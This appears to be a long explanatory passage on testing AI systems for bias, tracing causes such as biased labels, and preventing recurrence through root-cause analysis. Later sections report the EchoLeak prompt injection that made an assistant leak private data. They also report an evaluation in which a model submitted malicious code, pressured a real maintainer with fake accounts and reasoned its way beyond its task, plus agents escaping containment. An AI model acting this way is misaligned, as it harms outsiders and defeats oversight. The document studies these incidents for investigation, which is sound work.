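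Many organisations skip this arithmetic and compare the gap with a fixed threshold. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that a threshold treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They propose testing whether chance could plausibly explain the gap, given the size of the group. They calculate that if a model refuses 30% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least six refusals to count as evidence of worse treatment. If it refuses 90%, a group smaller than 35 can't provide such evidence even if the model refuses every member. This matters most for groups defined by several characteristics, such as older women in one ethnic minority, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people in the group.

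However, a statistical test can't fully replace the threshold. With millions of applications, a gap of a tenth of a point would be statistically significant, and someone would still have to decide whether it was worth fixing. The lender needs the threshold to decide which gaps matter and the test to check whether it has found one.

### The repayments nobody sees

All these figures assume that the lender can tell which applicants are creditworthy, but it can't tell this for the applicants it refused. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the example of the US lending platform LendingClub, whose public records for 2012 cover 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Nobody observed whether the rejected applicants, 86% of the total, would have repaid.

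Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that data on only the people who got loans cannot show whether a lender is fair by the measure it cares about, the approval rate in each group among applicants who would repay. Everyone in that data was approved, so the approval rate among those who repaid is 100% in both groups, and the gap is zero however biased the lender is.

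The lender could instead estimate who would have repaid. Suppose its estimates are right for group A but identify only 700 of the 1,200 creditworthy people refused in group B. Group B's rate of wrongful refusal would then appear to be 700 out of 9,500, or 7.4%, and the lender would conclude that it was treating group B slightly better than group A. This mistake is likely if the estimates rely on the same thin records as the model does.

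Statisticians have a correction for missing outcomes, but it requires a characteristic that predicts repayment and had no separate influence on who got a loan. A lender that scores applicants on everything useful has no such characteristic left. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable characteristic in either.

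Lending to a random sample of refused applicants avoids these problems, but the lender would lose money on many of the loans. On the invented figures, only 4,400 of the 50,000 people refused each year would have repaid, about one in eleven. The lender could sample only people just below the cut-off, who are more likely to repay, but it would then learn nothing about creditworthy people with much lower scores.

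### Three kinds of test

Comparing error rates by group is the most direct test of bias when outcomes are available. This is easier for hospitals than for lenders, because hospitals can see which patients come back. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) used 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida to test models that predict readmission within 30 days. The models produced more false negatives (patients rated low-risk who then came back) among White patients and more false positives among Black patients. If a hospital used these ratings to give extra support to high-risk patients, White patients who needed it would be more likely to miss out. The researchers caution against taking these differences at face value, because readmissions also reflect access to care.

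*Calibration by group* means that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. In the same study, one common readmission score predicted a readmission rate of 18.6% for Black patients in Maryland, whose actual rate was 12.8%. For White patients, it predicted 12.9%, and the actual rate was 11.1%. The score overstated the risk for both groups, but by much more for Black patients.

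A lender can run this test on loans it has already made. If 10% of group A borrowers with a predicted default risk of 10% default, but only 6% of group B borrowers with the same prediction do, the model is probably scoring group B too harshly. A gap like this is a strong reason to look further, but finding no gap doesn't rule out bias, because the test leaves out everyone the lender refused.

*Paired inputs* are two applications that are identical except for a protected characteristic or something that signals it, such as a name. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of job applications with distinctively Black or White names and asked language models whether to call each candidate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total.

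They used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the result. The test ignores pairs where both candidates got the same answer. If names made no difference, the remaining 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. The test subtracts one from the difference between the two sides of the split, squares the result and divides by the number of split pairs, so 509² ÷ 1,396 gives about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

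Paired tests need no repayment data, and they isolate the effect of the characteristic. But they can't detect a disparity that enters through the rest of the file. If more people in group B are paid in cash, and bank statements understate their income, the model could make the same decision on two files that differ only in the characteristic and still refuse more good applicants in group B.

### Why the measures disagree

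A model can pass one of these tests and fail another even when the arithmetic is correct. Imagine a simpler lender whose model gives only high and low scores. In both groups, 90% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores would repay, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The lender approves everyone with a high score and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
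| High score, approved | 800 | 500 |
| Low score, refused | 200 | 500 |
| Would repay | 760 | 550 |
| Would repay, but refused | 40 | 100 |
| Rate of wrongful refusal | 5.3% | 18.2% |

Group B's rate of wrongful refusal is more than three times group A's, because more of its members have low scores. To lower group B's rate to 5.3%, the lender would have to approve about 355 of its members with low scores, of whom about 284 would default. It would also have to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. A lender generally can't have both calibrated scores and equal error rates unless the groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

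Comparing approval rates gives yet another answer, 80% against 50%. These rates are the easiest to measure because nobody has to know who would have repaid. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites US mortgage data for 2023, in which lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. That gap is a good reason to investigate, but the figures don't show how many of those refused would have repaid.

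The right measure depends on what the organisation does with the output. If the score decides who gets a loan, the main harm is refusing someone who would have repaid, so the lender should compare rates of wrongful refusal across groups. If the score sets the interest rate, calibration matters more, because a borrower whose risk the model overstates pays too much every month. Paired inputs are the best test of whether the model reacts to ethnicity or sex itself. The organisation also has to measure the right outcome, since a health-care algorithm that is fair on cost could still be unfair on health. The lender should choose both the measure and its tolerance before it sees any results.

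### Testing language models

A conventional scoring model gives the same application the same score every time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Suppose a model approves a certain application 90% of the time, whatever name is on it. If a tester runs it once with each of two names, the answers will differ 18% of the time by chance alone.

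Testers deal with this by submitting each version many times and comparing the approval rates. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), for example, researchers repeated each multiple-choice question five times for 480 images, and racial differences in the model's salary estimates persisted. Testers can also reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, though Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

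Repeating one application a thousand times shows only how the model handles that application, so a test also needs many different ones. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The models' average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, but on a single résumé either version could get the higher estimate. The versions also differed in wording, for example describing a man as "technical" and a woman as "understanding". When the researchers made the wording identical, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models but not others.

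Agarwal and colleagues tested four small open models on 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused in five US states. They gave each model every application twice, once with the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Everything about the applicant stayed the same.

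Three of the four models refused applications significantly more often when the neighbourhood was a minority one. The largest gap was in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was White. The fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the minority one. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably reduce the gap and sometimes widened it.

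These are large effects, but the prompt stated the minority share of each neighbourhood, which a careful lender would leave out. The models are also far weaker than today's best, and newer models have done better in tests based on names. Gao and colleagues found that no model they tested from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Most favoured Black names slightly, by up to 3.01 percentage points, which is also unequal treatment.

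Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, one would expect about two of the 36 to look significant by chance. A candidate's place in the list affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic trait did, and the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a position.

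Their result doesn't show that the models are fair. When the candidates were identical apart from one detail, the models ranked them equally every time, and when asked the purpose of such a request, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. Real applicants are never identical, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings of candidates who also differed in quality. They also added artificial disparities to some results to check that their method could detect them. The method reliably detected the larger disparities but not the smallest. A lender that wants to use a language model should do the same with its own prompt and application form, because a test that finds no bias in someone else's set-up may not apply to its own.

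### The data that testing requires

Except for paired tests, all of this requires knowing who belongs to which group. Deleting the ethnicity field prevents such comparisons, but a model can still infer ethnicity from addresses or names. Some organisations estimate ethnicity, but errors usually make a gap look smaller. If the invented lender assigned 2,000 creditworthy people from each group to the other group, its measured rates would be 8.2% and 11.2%, and a four-point gap would look like three.

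EU privacy law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to data on sex or age. The AI Act already made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but Orrick notes that it covered only providers of high-risk systems. A bank that bought its scoring model from a vendor could not rely on the exception.

The amendments that took effect in July 2026 extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that a user's actions can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. Providers can already use the exception to prepare for the high-risk rules.

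The conditions are strict, as the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January, according to the National Law Review. Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act allows an organisation to use such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, restrict access and reuse, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed them.

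A lender should therefore expect a regulator to ask why it didn't simply run paired tests on made-up applications. The lender can answer that paired tests miss any disparity that comes from differences in applicants' real records. The ban on access by other parties may be a bigger problem, because it could complicate hiring an outside auditor. The extension also doesn't require newly covered companies to test.

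## How is the cause of a biased output found?

The invented lender had contained its problem but still had four possible explanations for the extra refusals in group B: sparse records, software that mishandles cash wages, a model trained to predict early missed payments, and a badly placed cut-off. Investigators choose between explanations like these by finding a test whose result depends on which explanation is correct. A well-known example comes from American health care.

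### The hospital algorithm

Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually lack inside access and have to guess how a disparity arises. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had an algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, along with patients' later health records. Health systems and insurers use algorithms of this type to identify patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, they are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The large academic hospital in the study automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

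The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but the researchers also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

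To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm would be expected to match that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

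The algorithm's inputs included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race, so direct use of race could not explain the bias. Poor predictions for Black patients did not explain it either. The algorithm was trained to predict the next year's medical costs, its label, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An analyst who checked only these predictions would have concluded that the algorithm was fair.

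An algorithm that predicts cost accurately can be racially biased about health only if the relationship between cost and health differs by race, and the researchers found that it did. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. They had lower bills for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis. The algorithm correctly predicted that the health system would spend less on Black patients, and the hospital treated the low prediction as a sign of low need.

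If this explanation is right, a different label should change who reaches the top group. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, without using race, and changed only the label. The table shows the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
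|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study because only the label changed, and the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled. The new top group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which is a drawback only if the programme exists to save money rather than to help the sickest patients.

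Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The manufacturer had reason to hope for a different result, but its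 work confirmed the diagnosis. However, the calculation used stored records and did not measure who later received care.

### Seven possible causes and how to separate them

The computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag proposed a widely used scheme that sorts sources of harm by the stage at which they enter a system. The stages range from the state of the world recorded in the data to the way people use the finished product. The table adapts this scheme to the lender and gives a test for each cause.

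| Possible cause | What would have happened at the lender | Test that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical data | Group B defaulted more in the past because the lender charged it higher interest | Compare defaults between groups among customers who had the same terms; the difference should disappear |
| Sampling | The model saw too few past customers from group B | Train it on more and more records from group B; its errors for that group should keep falling |
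| Label | Early missed payments are a worse sign of default in group B | Keep the records and inputs, change only the label, and see whether the gap shrinks |
| Features (the inputs) | Software understates cash wages | Correct the incomes by hand in a sample of files and score them again with the same model |
| Threshold | The cut-off sits just above the scores of many good applicants in group B | Recalculate the gap at every possible cut-off; it should be large only near the present one |
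| Use | Loan officers overrule the model more often for group A | Compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions in each group |
| Feedback | Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so each new model knows less about group B | Compare successive versions; the gap should grow, and shrink when the training data include some randomly approved applicants |

The hospital study can be read as a series of such tests. If a shortage of data on Black patients had caused the bias, the cost predictions should have been less accurate for them, but they were not. A badly placed threshold can't explain the result either, because the simulated selection raised the Black share at every threshold above the median. The doctors could not have created the gap, because it was already present in the scores they received. Extra care might have distorted the results by improving the health of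 the patients with the highest scores, but the researchers checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

Historical inequality is the only alternative explanation that Obermeyer and colleagues could not rule out, because it is part of the cause. They suggest several reasons why Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. One trial they cite found that Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Their study doesn't establish how much each reason contributes, but it does show that the choice of label carried the difference in spending into the scores.

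The lender would do well to start with the quickest tests. It can check the threshold and the officers' decisions in an afternoon from records it already has, and correcting incomes in a few hundred files might take a week. Changing the label takes longer because the lender has to wait until the loans end to see who repaid in full, and even then it won't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

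### When more information makes a model worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a poor model more information, as many developers would, can make it worse when the label is a biased proxy for what people care about. The model gets better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the outcome that matters.

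The lender might consider adding an input for how applicants receive their wages. The invented figures below are for customers who missed one payment on an earlier loan, half of whom receive their wages in cash.

| | Paid in cash | Paid by bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Miss a payment in the first year (the label) | 40% | 20% |
| Fail to repay the loan (the true outcome) | 10% | 14% |

People with irregular wages can miss a due date without being in serious trouble, so a missed payment is a weaker predictor of whether they will repay. Without the wage information, the model gives everyone in the table the same 30% risk. With it, the model predicts missed payments more accurately but rates cash-paid customers as twice as risky as the others, even though they are safer. If cash wages are common in group B, the extra information widens the gap.

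Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the new feature. If, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with Y′ and negatively with Y, or the other way round, adding Z increases the model's average squared error on Y. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in Z, meaning that each additional unit of Z changes the prediction by the same amount.

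Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, however many places the programme had.

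An investigator should therefore examine the label before adding features. But the condition depends on the true outcome, which is often missing. In a second example, covering 25,918 felony arrests, the researchers had records of later arrests but not of later crimes. Whether including the neighbourhood of an arrest improved predictions of crime depended on an assumption about offending in heavily policed areas that nobody could check. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people where possible. For the lender, that might mean following a few hundred loans to the end.

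*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare labels before anyone trains a full model. The method, AEquity, estimates how many examples a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in a group's records. The network compresses and reconstructs each record, and the researchers track how quickly its errors fall as the sample grows. If two groups with the same label need very different numbers of examples, the label may describe different kinds of people in each group.

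The method was tested on a re-creation of the hospital case with 1,024 patient records. Among patients rated high-risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a scale where each unit is a doubling, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. With chronic conditions as the label instead of total cost, there was no statistically significant difference.

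The method can also help distinguish two data problems. If combining the groups lowers the estimate to that of the better-represented group, the sample probably had too few records from the other group, and balanced data should help. If the combined estimate stays high, the disadvantaged group's records are probably more varied, and the team needs more data from that group in particular. On chest X-rays, collecting data in this way cut the gaps in accuracy between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

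AEquity looks useful as a quick screen, but the hospital test was made easier by the researchers already knowing which label was at fault. A team has to think of a better label before it can compare that label with the current one. Groups can also differ for reasons other than bias, such as age, and a non-significant result from about 1,000 records could mean that the test missed a modest difference.

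### Who chose the label, and who checked it?

The technical finding that the label was cost does not explain why anyone chose cost or why nobody objected. The manufacturer had sensible reasons. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurance claims record costs accurately, and there is no single precise measure of health. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and raise some other costs, such as those of primary care. Avoidable costs would therefore have been a better label, even for a hospital whose only aim was to save money.

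The industry's main check had the same flaw as the algorithm. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. A test that treats cost as the right answer can't show that cost is the wrong thing to predict. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies were building similar tools, so a buyer who compared products would have had little reason to question this one.

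The hospital already had the health records needed to find the problem, and the manufacturer could reproduce the result on its own data once someone asked. Apparently nobody had the job of comparing the scores with patients' health separately for each race.

At the lender, an investigator would ask who chose early missed payments as the label, what else they considered, who approved the choice, and what the validation team compared the predictions with. The investigator might find that loans take five years to repay but the developers had only six months to build a model, and that the validators rated it highly because it predicted early missed payments well. In that case, the lender needs a better label and a rule that someone outside the development team compares any proxy with the true outcome in each group. If it changes only the label, the next team with a six-month deadline could easily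 make a similar choice.

### Does a failure have a root cause?

Some accident theorists deny that an accident has a single root cause, even though questions like these seem to lead to one. On their view, the "root cause" in a report is where the investigators stopped looking. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresees. Leveson's point that a system can cause harm with no part broken is another reason to doubt that there is a single root cause.

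The bias in the hospital case depended on both the cost label and the difference in spending. The label would have done little harm if equally sick Black and White patients had cost the same, and the difference in spending would have affected the scores much less if the label had measured health instead. A better industry check might have caught the combination. Calling the label the root cause is a choice about which of the two to act on.

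In practice, the objection also means that investigators often can't divide a gap among its causes. Suppose the lender's gap is 4 points. Correcting the cash wages alone removes 1 point and changing the label alone removes 1.5, but doing both might remove 3.5, because some applicants score so far below the cut-off that they need both corrections to be approved. There is then no correct answer to how much of the gap the label caused.

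*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes to its training had each looked beneficial, but might have made the model more flattering when combined. Checking each change separately could therefore have missed the cause.

In practice, investigators should look for contributing factors they can change, whether or not any of them counts as the root cause. The software company could not have ended unequal access to health care, but replacing a label removed 84% of the measured excess. This result is a good argument against concluding from Perrow that investigation is pointless.

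However, what investigators can change depends on whom they work for. The manufacturer would find a faulty label, the hospital might find that its doctors needed training, and neither would list unequal access to care. Aviation accident investigators guard against this by classifying factors at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the organisation. The lender could similarly list every factor it finds, including those outside its control, and name who could change each one. It should also ask for evidence that changing a factor changes the result, as the hospital researchers had for the label. Otherwise the list can grow to include company problems that didn't contribute to the biased output.

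### General-purpose models and agents

A credit model has one label and a fixed set of inputs, so an investigator can change them one at a time to look for the cause of a biased output. A general-purpose model has had several kinds of training on vast amounts of text, and the company using it usually has no access to the training or the text. An agent can also read web pages, run programs and spend money, so its output may depend on something it read an hour earlier.

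Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the possible causes into three kinds, each of which requires different records.

| Kind of cause | What it includes | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and human feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | System documentation, logs of changes between versions, logs from the connecting code |
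| Contextual factors | Vague or conflicting tasks, faulty tools or too many of them, false or malicious information | The user's requests, everything the agent read, and the version, state and errors of each tool |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its outputs and its actions |

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the last step before the incident. The researchers use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as people do.

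Outsiders can work out little about the cause of a biased output without the developer's records. When a Korean chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups, its entry in the AI Incident Database was based only on public information and listed the cause as "distributional bias". With fuller records, an investigator might have been able to tell, for example, whether the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training had received poor instructions. The developer could rewrite those instructions in a day, whereas a fault in the training text might take months to fix.

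One example is EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The assistant may have processed the instructions as the user's own, or it may have identified them as coming from someone else and followed them anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix only the first problem. To tell which one occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, but Microsoft's public advisories included none of these.

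Companies often delete such records quickly. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing. If the lender had such a contract for an agent that advised applicants, and kept no logs itself, it might learn from complaints that group B was getting worse advice but never find out why. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where an agent handles risky tasks, such as financial decisions. Their scheme is a proposal illustrated with public cases, so there is no evidence yet on whether it helps investigators reach better answers. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its output.

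### Replaying an incident

If the records survive, investigators can rerun an incident with some of the facts changed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, did this after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. The incident did not involve bias, but the institute also had to weigh competing explanations.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so one explanation was that it mistakenly believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. If so, better information should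 have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, an agent's earlier work is condensed into a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added between 2 and 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. They ran 25 replays at each number of clarifications, and separately asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

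With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 replays. Lack of information therefore can't fully explain the behavior. Neither can the misleading wording of the model's original notes, because the researchers had replaced terms such as "persona" with neutral ones in every replay.

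Another clue is that the model often gave bad reasons for saying the maintainer wasn't real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers have such files. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have favored the maintainer being real, but the researchers found no clearly invalid argument for that conclusion. They conclude that Mythos 5 probably used a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task.

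The reason it did so is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded completed tasks even when the reasoning behind them was poor, but they had no access to the details of the training, so their evidence is indirect. The replays also began when the attack was well under way, so they show what failed to stop it, but its original cause may be different.

In a broader test on 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

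The lender could use the same method on an agent that gave a group B applicant poor advice. It would restore the conversation to the point before the advice, change only the detail that signals her group, and run each version perhaps 100 times. If the advice was poor in both versions, the cause would more likely be something else in her file or in the agent's instructions. Asking the agent whether it treats the groups differently would be a poor substitute, because Mythos 5 could describe the harm correctly and still commit it.

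The model's behaviour was only one factor in the UK AISI incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, then its standard practice, and the usual safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. UK AISI reported that staff learned of the problem when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. By then the malicious code was already on a public site.

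Other developers had similar incidents that year. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. That does not fully explain why the models attacked, and UK AISI's network alarm did work. But any organisation that runs such tests can monitor its agents more closely before it knows why they misbehave. UK AISI has since added monitoring of its evaluations and tightened the isolation of its test systems.

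## How is the same failure kept from happening again?

Suppose the lender's investigation finds two conditions behind the extra refusals in group B. The software that reads bank statements understates cash wages, and the model predicts missed payments in the first year instead of failure to repay. Correcting both should shrink the gap from 4 points to about 0.5. Next year's applicants will benefit only if someone chooses an action, takes responsibility for it, tests it, decides what would count as success, and checks later that it still works.

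### From a cause to a lasting change

Hospitals have been trying to prevent repeat failures for longer than AI companies have. Since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them to analyse the causes of their most serious accidents. *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) explains that at many organisations the analysis became a formality for accreditation. The National Patient Safety Foundation tried to fix this with *RCA2* (2015). The name, read as "RCA squared", stands for "root cause analysis and action". Its expert panel included "action" because it considered an analysis pointless unless someone carried out the resulting actions and measured whether they worked.

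Under this guidance, a team of four to six people who were not involved in the event starts work within 72 hours. The team proposes the most effective actions it can think of, and the chief executive or another senior manager approves or rejects each one. A manager who rejects an action must record the reason and share it with the team, which can then propose something else.

Each action gets one named owner, with a deadline and the authority and resources to carry it out. The foundation advises against assigning an action to a committee, because that weakens accountability and makes success less likely. The lender might give its head of data a budget to correct the wage software and a deadline of 1 March.

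The owner's work also needs a measure, with an expected result and a date for checking it. A *process measure* shows whether people carried out the action, and an *outcome measure* shows whether it worked. For a new device that encourages staff to clean their hands, the foundation suggests observing 100 encounters with patients over seven days and expecting staff to comply in 95% of them. The matching outcome measure is a 20% fall in infections that staff pass to patients. An organisation needs both, because the lender could correct every wage reading and still leave the gap unchanged.

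### Stronger and weaker actions

The guidance ranks actions higher the less they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, developed the ranking in 2001 from a similar one for protecting workers. The table gives some of the foundation's examples, with possible equivalents for an AI system.

| Strength | In a hospital | For an AI system |
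|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Replace revolving doors with sliding ones to prevent falls; use tubes that fit only the right connector; remove unnecessary steps | Train the model on a better label; make the release software reject any model whose gap exceeds the limit; drop an input that nobody needs |
| Intermediate | Have two nurses calculate a risky dose independently; add computer alerts for drug interactions; use checklists; reduce workloads | Have an officer decide without seeing the model's score, then compare; flag incomes that don't match other records; use a release checklist; give officers fewer files |
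| Weaker | Have one nurse review another's calculation; add warning labels; write a new policy; train staff | Have an officer review the model's decision; warn officers that scores may be too low for people paid in cash; tell a chatbot in its instructions to be fair; run a course on bias |

Having two nurses calculate a dose separately counts as an intermediate action, but having one nurse check another's finished calculation counts as a weaker one. The same difference applies to human review of AI, because an officer who sees a low score before opening the file may simply agree with it, like a nurse checking a finished calculation.

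An instruction to a language model is like a policy memo. When Agarwal and colleagues told models to ignore an applicant's neighbourhood, the models did not reliably do so.

The foundation accepts that weaker actions are often necessary. Staff need training to use a new system, for example, and a warning can go out the day someone finds a fault. But the foundation wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. It also rejects "human error" as a root cause, because retraining or disciplining one person doesn't stop colleagues in the same conditions from making the same mistake.

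A strong action can still address the wrong problem. If the lender's release software automatically blocked any model that predicted early missed payments less accurately for group B, nobody could forget to apply the check. But the check wouldn't detect the lender's problem, because early missed payments are the wrong quantity to predict.

### The evidence from hospitals

Hospitals often choose weak actions. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York state carried out between 2001 and 2008. Among the 106 that proposed solutions, the most common was training, followed by process changes and reminders about existing policy. After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators concluded that the policy on counting sponges was effective "as written" and recommended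 emphasising it again at staff meetings.

Objects left in patients, medication errors and surgery on the wrong part of the body all recurred during the eight years, despite repeated analyses. Kellogg and colleagues suspect the weak solutions were the reason. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals that chose stronger solutions, and it examined what teams proposed rather than what staff then did. A hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year may also never eliminate such events.

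The pattern extends beyond one hospital. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, rated the strength of all 760 recommendations in 214 reports from Hong Kong's public hospitals over two years. They classed 82% as weak, 15% as medium and 2% as strong. Training and education alone made up 61%. In one case, a patient got the wrong dose of an antibiotic, partly because a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist had communicated unclearly. The investigators did not establish what had been unclear, and recommended sharing the case at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

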